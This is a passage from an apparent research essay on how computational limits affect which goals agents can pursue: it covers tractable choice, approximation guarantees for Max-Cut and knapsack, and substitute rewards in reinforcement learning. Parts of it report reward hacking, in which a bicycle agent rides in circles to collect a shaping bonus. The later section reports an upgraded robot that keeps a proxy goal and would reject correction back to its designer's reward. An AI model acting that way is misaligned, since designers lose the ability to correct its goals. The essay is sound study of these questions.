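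The trader who charges for circular swaps can't easily exploit such an agent either. When there are only two or three options, the agent can evaluate each one exactly by its real goal and pick the best, so it won't trade in a circle. Its choices become inconsistent when it faces many decisions at once. A trader would have to exploit the difference between its large choices and its small ones, which is harder, though the theorem doesn't rule it out.

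This complicates Taylor's claim that stronger agents come closer to maximising expected utility. If the number of decisions is fixed, an agent with enough computing power can choose perfectly for any of these goals. But powerful agents tend to take on more decisions. If the number of decisions grows with computing power, an agent with an inseparable goal may keep getting more of what it wants without ever becoming consistent in this sense.

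### People who decide one thing at a time

People do bracket their choices, considering each one separately, and they often end up worse off. Suppose you can have £48 for certain or an even chance of £100. In a separate decision, you must either lose £50 for certain or accept an even chance of losing £100. Many people prefer a certain gain but would rather gamble than accept a certain loss, so they take the £48 and the risky loss. This gives them equal chances of being £48 up or £52 down. The risky gain and the certain loss would have given them equal chances of being £50 up or £50 down, which is £2 better either way.

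Camara's review of the evidence includes an experiment by Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker, who found that many people bracket so narrowly that they choose combinations like this, which are worse than another available combination whatever their attitude to risk. Rabin and Weizsäcker also proved that anyone who judges such gambles one by one will choose a worse combination in some pair of decisions, unless their attitude to a gamble never changes with how much money they have. Outside the laboratory, researchers have found signs of bracketing in savers, eBay bidders, people spending food stamps, and ten years of MBA admissions interviews. New York taxi drivers also seem to decide how much to work one day at a time.

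This fits the theorems, but they can't explain it. Two decisions with two options each give only four combinations, which are easy to compare, and the difficulty Camara describes begins with far more decisions. Perhaps people bring into the laboratory a habit that makes sense in a supermarket with thousands of products. But experiments have also linked bracketing to how the options are worded and to the wish for self-control, and people may bracket because they don't notice that two decisions are related.

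Bracketing is also weak evidence of what people want. Someone who takes the £48 and the risky loss doesn't prefer being £2 poorer, and would probably choose differently if shown the combined totals. An economist who knew only their choices could still describe them as maximising a utility function, but that function would treat a pound from one decision as different from a pound from another.

### How much of this reaches goals

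The theorems bear most directly on the word "consistently" in the weakened claim. If P ≠ NP, one agent may be able to choose consistently across large sets of decisions while another with the same computational budget cannot, because their goals are structured differently. Defenders of strong orthogonality can accept this, because someone whose pay depended on the square root of the total would have the same trouble.

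The advantage of separable goals also depends on what options the agent faces. Camara's results in their favour apply when the options in one decision don't limit the options in another. If the paperclip maximiser has a fixed supply of steel to divide among projects that each need a certain amount, it has to find the most valuable set of projects that fits, which is NP-hard even though the projects' values add up. A single option can also be hard to evaluate because of how someone else has described it. In one of Camara's examples, an investor gets an offer whose profits depend on whether a route of a certain length connects a set of cities. Evaluating that offer may be intractable even for an investor with the simplest goal. Since almost every real project competes with others for materials, energy or time, a separable goal probably saves an agent much less computation in practice than the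 theorems suggest.

They also don't apply to any single set of decisions, because an agent could have the best answers for that set, and for any finite number of others, stored in memory. But it can't choose perfectly in all possible cases with a single method that runs in polynomial time. Camara, in *Tractable Choice*, a 2023 summary, discusses a method that finds the best option within a minute in 99 per cent of cases and would need a year for the rest. A sensible agent could stop after a minute and take something worse in the remaining 1 per cent. Camara agrees that this may be reasonable, but points out that it breaks the standard definition of rationality, which requires the best choice every time. In that case the definition is at fault. The reply is sound, but it implies that an agent may lose almost nothing by failing to be consistent in this strict sense.

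How much deliberation a goal requires depends on which cases the agent meets. Bossaerts (2026), in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, reports that people's performance and effort on hard problems seem to vary with the difficulty of the particular case. People also don't seem to decide in advance how much effort a case deserves.

Another objection is that people aren't the idealised computers of the theory. Camara replies that the argument doesn't require them to be. If someone could make the choices that are intractable according to the theorems, we could pose a hard problem to them as a set of gambles and read the solution off their choices. It would be astonishing if people could do this, and there is no sign that they can.

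The most important limit of Camara's result is that tractability restricts only the utility function that an agent's choices reveal, if they reveal any. Camara distinguishes this function from the one the agent cares about. An agent that wants people to be equally happy can keep that goal while using methods that no utility function would explain. To be consistent, it would have to choose as though it wanted something else, and on large problems it might then do far worse at achieving what it cares about. The trilemma therefore gives it a reason to keep the goal and give up consistency.

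An outside observer might misjudge either agent. The one that insists on consistency looks as if it has a separable goal, and the one that doesn't may look as if it has no stable goal. More observation may not help. In an earlier paper that Camara discusses, Echenique, Golovin and Wierman modeled shoppers with budgets and showed that if any utility function fits a finite record of purchases, a tractable one does too. Such a record could therefore never prove that a shopper's goal is too hard to pursue.

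## Which goals can be pursued well by shortcuts?

Under Camara's trilemma, an agent can give up consistency and settle for a reasonably good result. How good that result can be depends on the goal. For some intractable goals, a fast method can achieve 99 per cent of the best possible outcome, while for others no fast method can guarantee a worthwhile result unless P = NP.

### Diminishing returns

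Suppose an agent can put up radio masts at two of three sites to serve six villages. Site A covers villages {1, 2, 3, 4}, site B covers {1, 2, 5} and site C covers {3, 4, 6}. A greedy agent always takes the site that adds the most new villages. It starts with A, which covers four. Either remaining site then adds one more, for a total of five. Choosing B and C would cover all six.

The agent could check every pair if there were only three sites. There are about 10<sup>85</sup> ways to place 50 masts on 1,000 sites, but greedy choice needs fewer than 50,000 evaluations.

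Greedy choice does well here because of diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. A new mast never adds more villages to a large set of masts than it would have added to a smaller set within it. In symbols, if S is part of T and x is outside T,

$$f(S \cup \{x\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{x\}) - f(T)$$

The classic analysis is by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978), in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions*. If returns diminish and an extra item never does harm, an agent that picks K items greedily always gets at least this share of the best possible value:

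$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)^{K}$$

The guarantee is 75 per cent of the best value for two items, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, as K grows. The best set always contains an item that would close at least 1/K of the gap between what the agent has and the best value. The greedy agent takes an item at least as good, so after K picks at most (1 − 1/K)<sup>K</sup> of the original gap remains. In the mast example, it got five sixths of the best value, which is more than the guarantee.

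More thought improves the guarantee, but slowly. In *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) analysed methods that try every possible set of q starting items and complete each one greedily. When choosing ten items from a hundred, trying each item as the starting point raises the guarantee from about 65 to 69 per cent but multiplies the work by about a hundred. They proved that no method with the same order of work can guarantee more. Their proof is based on how many sets the agent has to evaluate, so it doesn't depend on whether P equals NP.

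Now suppose that only full coverage has any value, perhaps because the masts carry an alarm that must reach everyone. An agent that still picks sites by counting villages takes A first, misses a village and achieves nothing of value. Judging single sites by the new goal doesn't help, because no site has any value on its own. Returns no longer diminish, since adding C once B is in place provides the full value.

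No better shortcut will work for this all-or-nothing goal in general. A method that guaranteed even 1 per cent of the best value would have to find full coverage whenever it is possible, and deciding whether K sites can cover every village is NP-hard. So two agents can face the same sites and have the same best choice, even though only one of them can count on getting 63 per cent of the best value and the other has no guarantee of getting any.

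Many human goals, such as being well fed or well informed, have diminishing returns. Such goals often fail Camara's separability test. Coverage, for example, fails it because a village that two masts reach counts only once. The goals that an agent can pursue consistently therefore differ from those it can pursue well.

### Almost everything or almost nothing

In the knapsack problem, an agent with a fixed capacity wants the most valuable load that fits. The paperclip maximiser with a limited supply of steel had this problem. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) uses the example of a shopper with a budget to help argue that in most situations nobody can tractably maximise expected utility. Ten goods make 1,024 possible baskets, and a typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 goods.

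An agent can find a nearly perfect basket quickly, even if finding the perfect one is hard. Suppose there are 100 items, each of which fits on its own, and the most valuable is worth a million. The agent rounds every value down to a multiple of 100, which loses less than 100 per item and less than 10,000 in all. The best basket is worth at least a million, so the loss is at most 1 per cent. After rounding there are about a million possible totals, and for each one the agent only needs to remember the lightest basket that reaches it. Going through all the items takes about a hundred million steps, which a computer can do in about a second. Cutting the error to a tenth of a per cent takes ten times as long.

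When the numbers have many digits, finding the exact answer still takes far more steps than finding a close approximation. For Subset Sum, a special case of knapsack, a method in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) takes about 2<sup>0.49n</sup> steps, which is more than 10<sup>14</sup> for 100 items. A paperclip maximiser that insisted on using its steel perfectly would have to do this much computation to gain the last fraction of a per cent.

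The maximum clique problem is at the other extreme. An agent knows which people in a population of n trust each other, and wants the largest group in which everyone trusts everyone else. Naming any one person gives a group of one, which is within a factor of n of the largest. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee much better than that. For any fixed exponent c below 1, such as 0.99, every such method sometimes finds a group that is smaller than the largest by a factor of more than n<sup>c</sup>.

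Knapsack and maximum clique are both NP-hard, but fast algorithms can get arbitrarily close to the best knapsack solution, while none can do so for maximum clique unless P = NP. NP-hardness alone is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent loses by taking shortcuts. The difference between the two problems is compatible with strong orthogonality, but it strongly supports the part of the weakened claim about how well agents pursue their goals.

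### What the Unique Games proof settles

For some goals, fast methods can guarantee a fixed share of the best outcome but no more. One example is Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A manager faces this problem when splitting staff into two teams to separate as many pairs of rivals as possible. A fast, greedy method is to place people one at a time, each on the team with fewer of their rivals. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), this separates at least half of all the pairs of rivals.

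In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a method for dividing people into two teams that separates, on average, at least about 0.878 times the largest possible number of rival pairs. It first solves an easier problem, called a semidefinite relaxation, which assigns each person an arrow in a many-dimensional space instead of a team and aims to point rivals' arrows as far apart as possible. It then cuts the space in half at random through the centre, and the people whose arrows fall in each half form a team. If two rivals' arrows form an angle θ, the cut separates them with probability θ/π, while the pair adds (1 − cos θ)/2 to the easier problem's total. The probability is always at least about 0.878 times that amount, which gives the guarantee.

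For three decades nobody knew whether a fast method could guarantee more than 0.878. *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (2026) traces how researchers proved that beating 83/84 was NP-hard, and later that beating 16/17, or about 0.941, was too. The range between 0.878 and 0.941 remained open, although a 2007 paper closed the gap assuming the Unique Games Conjecture.

Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, from 2002, is about puzzles in which each clue links two unknowns and the value of either one fixes the value of the other. For example, a clue might be that Bob works the shift after Ann's on a rotating schedule. If some schedule satisfies every clue, it is easy to find by trying each shift for Ann and following the clues from there. Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes extremely hard when a few clues may conflict. More exactly, he conjectured that for any small ε, and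 with enough possible values for each unknown, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which some answer satisfies a share 1 − ε of the clues from puzzles in which no answer satisfies even a share ε.

In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that, as a result, for a whole range of problems it is NP-hard to find an approximation even slightly better than the one semidefinite relaxation provides. The *OpenAI Math Collection* also has a proof for Max-Cut that doesn't rely on the conjecture. So if P ≠ NP, the limit of 0.878 is a property of the goal itself, and no new fast algorithm will raise it.

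The ratio depends on what one counts. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of rivals and the best division separates 990. In a case this favourable, Goemans and Williamson's method separates at least 936 on average, about 95 per cent of the best number. But it can leave up to 64 pairs together on average, where the best division leaves 10. A manager who counts failures will think this is very poor, even though counting failures and counting successes rank every division in the same order. OpenAI's papers prove that keeping the failures within any fixed multiple of the minimum is NP-hard.

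A random division, which takes no thought, separates 500 pairs on average, and the method achieves about 89 per cent of the possible improvement from 500 to 990. This share is the same whichever quantity the manager counts.

### Assumptions that failed

Two other beliefs about difficulty turned out to be wrong in the same month. Textbook methods solve 3SUM in about n<sup>2</sup> steps and find the shortest route between every two points in a network in about n<sup>3</sup>, so both problems were already tractable. After decades without a substantial improvement, many researchers had based work on the assumption that these exponents could not come down. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

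An agent would hardly notice the speedup from the new 3SUM method. Ignoring constant factors, the method saves less than 2 per cent of the work on a list of a billion numbers, and the list would need about 2<sup>1250</sup> numbers for the method to halve the work.

Researchers had shown how to translate 3SUM and shortest routes into a problem about triangles in networks, and took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard, because a fast method for it would also solve the others quickly. Anthropic's model Claude then found a fast method for the kind of triangle problem that the translations can produce. It adapts an old way of multiplying tables of numbers and skips the steps that contribute only to unneeded entries. Through the translations, the same method gave faster solutions to 3SUM, shortest routes and many other problems, which overturned the assumptions about their difficulty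 together. A web of equally hard problems is therefore closer to one piece of evidence of difficulty than to many independent pieces.

However, translations don't always carry over a useful improvement. Computational Complexity points out that the new algorithm for 3-SAT gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating a route into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The algorithm did remove the exponential time hypothesis as a reason to believe that trying every group of k people is essentially the best way to find a clique of that size, though this may still be true. The limit on approximating the largest clique is unaffected because it needs only P ≠ NP.

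### Planning one step at a time

When decisions come one after another, a plan must include a choice for every situation that might arise, so the number of plans grows exponentially. An agent that maximises expected utility can avoid searching through them by working backwards. It finds the best option at each final decision, treats that decision as an outcome with the option's expected utility, and then moves one step earlier. The work grows only in proportion to the size of the tree of decisions and chance events. This method works because every part of an optimal plan is itself optimal.

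Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017), in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, show how other preferences break this rule. Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Suppose a game ends with nothing three times in four and otherwise lets you choose between a certain $3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. At the start, planning to gamble gives you a 20 per cent chance of $4,000, and planning to play safe gives you a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. With these preferences, you would plan to gamble, but if you reached the choice, you would want to play safe. Working backwards selects the safe option, which is the wrong plan by your initial preferences.

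Any theory that fits these preferences has this problem, but planning doesn't have to become intractable. In one such theory, weighted expected utility, the score of a gamble p is

$$v(p) = \frac{u(p)}{w(p)}$$

where u and w are two different averages over its outcomes. To find the best plan, the agent guesses the best score λ, solves an ordinary expected-utility problem with the utility u − λw, and uses the result to improve the guess. On trees with about 350,000 decisions, this took Gilbert and Spanjaard's computer less than a second and fewer than four rounds on average.

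The theory in their title is more permissive. It only compares gambles in pairs, so preferences can run in a circle. Finding the best plan by this standard is NP-hard if the agent must fix every choice in advance, but tractable if it may choose at random. Rock, paper, scissors shows roughly why randomness helps, since any fixed move loses to another, while an even mixture of the three breaks even on average against any opponent. An agent with such preferences can also plan quickly by working backwards, but this exposes it to the money pump unless it chooses a whole plan at the start and sticks to it.

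Even an expected-utility maximiser may need to keep track of the rewards it has already received. A delivery robot that wants to deliver as many parcels as possible can forget how many it has delivered. A robot that wants to deliver at least 500 has to keep count, because the count determines whether a risky route is worth taking. With 50 locations and 1,000 time steps, the first robot's plan is a table of 50,000 entries and the second's has about 25 million, which is a considerable increase but far from a combinatorial explosion. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes a general version of this method, in which the running total is added to the agent's description of its situation. The method also works for an agent that cares about its average result in the worst 5 per cent of cases.

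### Goals about an endless future

An agent that doesn't know how its world works has to learn before it can plan. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) examines goals written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with symbols for "always" and "eventually". For some of these goals, a learner can guarantee that, after a limited number of trials in any environment, it will very probably have a nearly optimal policy. The paper shows that these are the goals for which a fixed number of steps always settles whether the agent has succeeded. "Stay upright for 100 steps" meets this condition, but "never fall over" and "eventually reach the exit" do not.

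A version of their example has a room with two levers. Nearly every pull does nothing. With a small probability p, a pull of one lever opens the exit, while a pull of the other drops the agent into a pit for ever. The agent can practise and start again, but until something happens it has no idea which lever is which. To be 95 per cent sure of choosing correctly, it needs at least

$$N = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1-p)}$$

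pulls. That is about 2,300 if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p could be smaller still, no number of pulls is enough for every room. When Yang and colleagues ran existing learning algorithms on this problem, the amount of practice required rose steeply as p fell from one in ten to one in a thousand.

An agent that discounts the future doesn't have this problem. If each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before, everything after the first 459 steps makes up less than 1 per cent of the total. If the levers work only once in a million pulls, the exit will almost certainly open too late to matter, so choosing the wrong lever barely lowers this agent's total. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves more generally that a learner can give the guarantee for any goal whose value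 a program can calculate as accurately as desired from a long enough opening stretch of events, although learning may take a very long time.

These theorems show a real difference between goals, but it comes from a lack of information, not a lack of thinking time. An agent with unlimited computing power would still have to guess between the levers. The guarantee returns if the agent knows a little about its world. For example, if it knows that p is at least one in a thousand, it can work out how long to practise. An agent that wants something never to happen can therefore pursue that goal quite sensibly, though it can't guarantee near-optimal results in a world it knows nothing about.

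### Are real cases easier?

Most of these limits apply to the worst case, and some results suggest that real cases are easier. *New Performance Guarantees for the Greedy Maximization of Submodular Set Functions* (Laitila and Moilanen, 2015) proves stronger guarantees for greedy choice when the greedy set overlaps with the best set, and when the agent picks at least half of the candidates. Goemans and Williamson's method also did much better than 0.878 when the best division separated nearly all the rivals.

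On large problems nobody knows the best possible result, so even a long record of good results can't prove that a shortcut comes close to it. The proof requires a ceiling on the best result that is easy to compute, and diminishing returns provide one. After the greedy agent has chosen A and B and covered five villages, no pair of sites can cover more than those five plus whatever each member of the pair would add. C would add one village, and A and B would add none. So the agent knows, without checking the other pairs, that no pair can cover more than six villages and that its own choice covers at least five sixths of the best total. In Max-Cut, the score of the easier problem with arrows provides the same kind of ceiling.

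Researchers could show that a goal is easy in practice by collecting the cases that agents actually meet, without selecting the convenient ones, and checking whether a fast method stays close to the ceiling as the cases get larger. To test the weakened claim, they would have to do this for several goals with the same cases and computing budget. If the differences between the goals disappeared, the worst-case theorems would have little bearing on real agents. The all-or-nothing version of the mast problem would be hard to include, because an agent that has reached five villages when the ceiling is six can conclude only that full coverage might have been possible.

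Other agents may also influence which cases an agent meets. Cryptography works because people can produce hard problems whenever they like, and a rival who sets the terms of a deal could do the same. An agent whose goal is easy to pursue only in typical cases would be safer where no opponent chooses the cases it faces.

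## Can a limited agent do better by wanting something else?

A shortcut saves thought without changing the agent's goal. A more drastic approach is to give a limited agent a different goal from its designer's, so that it achieves more of what the designer wants. Researchers have studied this mainly in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from experience which behaviour earns the most reward, a number it receives at each step. Designers normally give the agent the same reward they use to judge it.

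Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, separate the two. The designer's reward scores the agent's behaviour, while the agent's own reward guides it. The optimal reward problem is to choose the agent's reward so that its behaviour scores as well as possible by the designer's. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, writes the solution as

$$R^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}\left[U_{R_O}(h) \mid h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\right]$$

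Here G(R) is the agent with reward R, M is its environment, and h is the history of the agent acting in M. U is the sum of the designer's reward R<sub>O</sub> over h, and the designer picks R from a set of candidates 𝓡. If 𝓡 includes R<sub>O</sub>, the best candidate does at least as well as R<sub>O</sub>.

An agent with unlimited computation gains nothing from a substitute reward, because it already maximises the designer's reward. A limited agent falls short of that maximum, and pursuing a substitute may help it earn more of the designer's reward. Here the designer looks for a substitute on purpose, whereas Hubinger and colleagues' fast proxies could arise in training without anyone intending them.

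### Worms in three corridors

Sorg and colleagues simulated a bird on a grid of nine squares. The grid has three dead-end corridors, joined at one end, with a worm at the far end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten. The bird sees the whole grid and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm is farther away than that, all moves look equally good and the bird picks one at random.

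The substitute reward also pays the bird for doing things it hasn't done lately:

$$R = \beta_E \, [\text{has just eaten}] + \beta_c \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action at once earns nothing, while repeating it after ten steps earns 90 per cent of β<sub>c</sub>. This makes a short-sighted bird explore systematically until a worm comes within range.

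For each planning depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best pair of weights and then ran the bird 200 times for 200,000 steps each. At depth 0 the bird moves at random whatever its reward, so the substitute doesn't help. From depth 8 up, the bird can always plan its way to the worm, and no substitute beats the designer's reward. At depths in between, the substitute helps a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would.

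In another experiment, the bird could plan without limit but saw the worm only when standing on the worm's square. It also did not remember which squares it had checked.

| Bird | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for food alone | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Moving at random | 0.0060 | about 167 |
| With the best substitute | 0.0745 | about 13 |
| Unlimited, remembering where it has looked | 0.1153 | about 9 |

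The bird that wanted only food did far worse than one moving at random because it got stuck exploring the same place. The best substitute goal closed about 63 per cent of the gap between random movement and the unlimited bird. It gave food a weight of 0.147 and actions the bird had not taken recently a weight of 0.989, so such an action could bring nearly seven times as much reward as a worm.

Food is about as easy to check as a goal can be, since the bird always knows whether it has just eaten. The goal was hard to pursue because the bird got no useful guidance until it was close to a worm. So a goal that is easy to check can still be a poor fit for a limited agent if the agent has to look far ahead before one action seems better than another.

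### Confusing rooms and short lives

Birds with other limits did best with other substitute goals. In one world, the middle of the grid was a dark room of two squares that the bird couldn't tell apart. The bird that wanted only food kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its model of the world predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. It ate 0.0138 worms per step. The best substitute goal penalized the bird for being where its predictions failed and gave it a small bonus for unfamiliar actions. The bird then walked around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, close to the maximum of 0.0903 for a bird that avoids the room.

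In a similar world, a fan blew the bird away from the worm, and the bird's model couldn't represent this. The substitute reward raised the bird's intake from 0.0335 to 0.0806. The reward tuned for the dark room worked almost as well here, and the reward tuned for the fan worked just as well in the dark room. In the last experiment, a two-jointed mechanical arm had to swing its tip above a line. The designer's reward depended only on the time this took. Rewarding the height of the tip at every moment gave better results, except when the learner's representation of the arm's position was too coarse to use it.

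The best substitute goal depends on how much time the agent has, and it can even reverse the designer's preferences. In Sorg's example, an agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 points each to the designer, or carry them past barriers to a pond and use them to catch fish, worth 1 point each. The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. If it has between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it can learn to fish but has too little time left to benefit, so the best reward makes worms very attractive and fish very unpleasant. With 26,000 steps or more, the best reward does the opposite, partly to stop the agent from eating its bait.

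### Worlds that stay too large

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the benefit of substitutes disappears as an agent's limits loosen. But this depends on how capable the agent is compared with its world, so even a very capable agent may benefit from them. Planning eight steps ahead was enough for the bird because its corridors were three squares long. If they were thirty squares long, it would have to plan 62 steps ahead. Sorg remarks that the real world is too large to model or learn exactly. An agent that takes on larger tasks as its abilities grow could therefore keep benefiting from substitutes.

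The experiments with the bird also didn't count the computation used to score each pair of weights against the bird's own limit, though scoring a single pair in the corridors meant simulating 10,000 steps of the bird's life. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) does count this computation. It divides a fixed amount of processor time between an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which learns from the designer's reward what reward to give the actor. The paper reports that this worked better than spending all the time on pursuing the designer's reward directly, both in Othello and in simple worlds made to illustrate the idea. So a substitute can be worth having even when the agent must use some of its own processor time to find it, though a few favourable cases don't show how often this is true.

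Researchers still use the two-level design. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews methods in which one process trains the agent on an adjusted reward while another improves the adjustment based on how well the agent does the true task. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes choosing the reward that leads to the best performance in environments where the agent never trained. In that case, the agent is limited by its narrow experience, which more thinking time might not fix.

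### Is the substitute a goal or a search aid?

A reward isn't always a goal in the ordinary sense, so a limited agent that does better with a different reward may not need a different goal. Sorg points out that a reward can specify what to do or how to do it. At one extreme, a designer could write a complete list of instructions and subtract a point whenever the agent departs from it. The agent wouldn't need to plan, because the designer would have done the thinking.

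A defender of strong orthogonality could say something similar about the bird. Suppose a bird wants only worms but, when no worm is in sight, follows a rule to take the action it has gone longest without taking. It might find about as many worms as the bird with the substitute. If so, the bird that wanted only food failed because of how it planned, and wanting only food is not a handicap in itself.

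A technique called potential-based reward shaping makes the distinction more exact. Sorg recounts how Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination, with a small bonus for travelling in the right direction. Without a matching penalty for travelling away, the agent rode in circles and collected the bonus on every lap. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* how to avoid this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

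$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the agent's discount on the future. Leave out the discount for simplicity, and let the potential rise by one point for every metre nearer to the destination. A lap that goes ten metres nearer and ten metres back then earns ten points and loses ten. Over any journey the intermediate terms cancel, and only the potentials of the first and last states remain. The best behaviour is therefore the same as before. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of added reward is sure to leave it unchanged in every environment.

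This kind of bonus is clearly a search aid. In 2003, Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several kinds of learner, the bonus has the same effect as starting with different estimates of how good each action is. Experience can then correct those estimates.

Sorg shows that when an agent's only limit is how far it plans, no substitute goal can beat the best search aid of this kind. If the potential of every state equals its true long-term value, even an agent that looks only one step ahead chooses perfectly. But someone has to work out those values, which can be the same computation that the agent couldn't do.

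Another limit is that many practical planners sample a few possible futures instead of examining them all. Sampling introduces errors at every stage of a plan, and a search aid whose total depends only on where the plan starts and ends can't correct them well. Sorg tested this in Othello. One agent learned a reward for the pieces on the board after each move, and another learned a search aid built from the same information. The two did about equally well when they planned two moves ahead, but the agent with the reward did better at sixteen. At thirty-two moves, the best versions of each were statistically indistinguishable. So changing an agent's goal can work better than aiding its search, but only under some limits on its planning.

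### Desires that evolution supplied

A problem similar to the designer's arises in evolution, where only descendants count, yet people enjoy food for its own sake. To explain why, *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) models an animal that must decide whether to eat. The animal estimates how much eating would change its chance of reproducing, and evolution can add a fixed amount of pleasure, y, to the act of eating. If successful reproduction is worth 1, the animal eats whenever its estimate plus y is above zero.

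They prove that the best y is zero if and only if eating and not eating are equally good, on average, in the cases where the animal sees no difference between them. In one of their examples, the true average advantage of eating is 1/6 plus half of the animal's estimate. When the animal sees no difference, eating is therefore better by 1/6 on average. The best y is a pleasure of 1/3. The animal then refuses food only when it thinks eating is worse by more than 1/3, which is exactly when the true average advantage is negative.

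Samuelson and Swinkels use the same reasoning to explain why a steak on the grill is more tempting than meat that still has to be hunted. A hunter can learn a lot about the dangers of a particular hunt but very little about whether there will be a famine next year. Natural selection therefore favours hunters who rely largely on their own judgement about hunting but find it hard to refuse food that is already there. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a seminar at Simon Fraser University, describes a similar division of knowledge, in which evolution supplies the knowledge that food is good and the individual knows where to find it.

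These models support the idea that imperfect agents do better with extra desires, but the main imperfection they model is a lack of knowledge. An animal with unlimited time to think would still eat too little if it started with the wrong beliefs about famine. The models are therefore weaker evidence about the effects of limited thinking than the planning-depth experiments are.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) replaces the designer's reward with evolutionary fitness and reviews evidence that some of the resulting desires are final goals. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and will cross an electrified grid to do so. If they explored only because they had learned that exploring leads to food, the desire to explore should fade once it no longer did. Experiments show that the desire persists, and children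 explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring has benefits.

### After an upgrade

An agent may keep its substitute goal after it no longer needs one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example that suggests how harmful this could be. Each day, a farming robot has a 1% chance of weather suitable for ploughing. It loses 1 point for each day it ploughs. The day after ploughing, it can either harvest for 100 points, which restarts the wait for suitable weather, or plough again. If it always harvests, it gains 99 points every 102 days on average, or about 0.97 a day.

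A robot that plans only one day ahead never ploughs, because ploughing lowers its reward that day and the harvest comes later. If we give it a substitute reward that counts a day of ploughing as 5, it ploughs when it can and then harvests, because harvesting is worth 100 and ploughing only 5.

If this robot could plan two days ahead, it would never harvest. After a day of ploughing, it would calculate that ploughing once more and then harvesting earns 105 points, while harvesting at once earns only 100 over the same two days. So it would plough again, and face the same choice the next day. Unlimited foresight wouldn't help, since under the substitute goal ploughing forever earns 5 points a day and harvesting earns only about 1.

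A search aid would have avoided this. It gives the robot 5 points for starting to plough and takes them back when the robot stops, so extra days of ploughing add no points. The table shows the average points per day, measured by the designer's reward.

| Reward that guides the robot | Plans one day ahead | Plans two days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 0 | 0.97 |
| Substitute | 0.97 | −1 |
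| Designer's reward plus search aid | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result about perfect planners in this example. If the reward for each state includes even a small fixed share of that state's value as a step towards later rewards, an agent that maximises this reward gets the worst possible score when the harvest is large enough and the wait long enough. They also show that a standard way of learning rewards from people's choices can produce this mistake, because someone who eats vegetables only for their health may look like someone who enjoys vegetables. The proof covers only this example, but they expect similar problems wherever an agent can rarely reach the best states and can stay as long as it likes in useful but unpleasant ones.

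If the upgraded robot judges changes by its current reward, as the agents in Everitt and colleagues' analysis do, it has no reason to go back to the designer's reward and will reject a change that makes it start harvesting. A goal that compensated for a lack of foresight can therefore remain stable after the agent gains foresight, at least when no other part of the system still uses the original goal. In Bratman and colleagues' design, the critic still uses the original goal, so it can replace the actor's reward when results get worse. The reward can also change as the learner improves. In an example from *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the reward first penalises only the worst action, and once the learner avoids that, it penalises the second worst as well.

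Some substitutes would fade on their own. If the bird in the dark room got better eyes and could tell the two squares apart, its predictions would become accurate and the penalty for errors would shrink towards zero. The bonus for unfamiliar actions also shrinks with experience, so the bird would eventually want only food. But for the bird that earned a bonus for fresh actions, a fresh action could still be worth nearly seven worms even if the bird could suddenly see every worm.

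## Do thinking costs change people's goals or only their plans?

Psychologists can't give people a new reward and rerun their lives, as Sorg could with a simulated bird. Instead, they usually model someone who makes the best use of limited time and attention, then check whether real people behave like the model. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) describes how to build such a model.

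### How to build a resource-rational model

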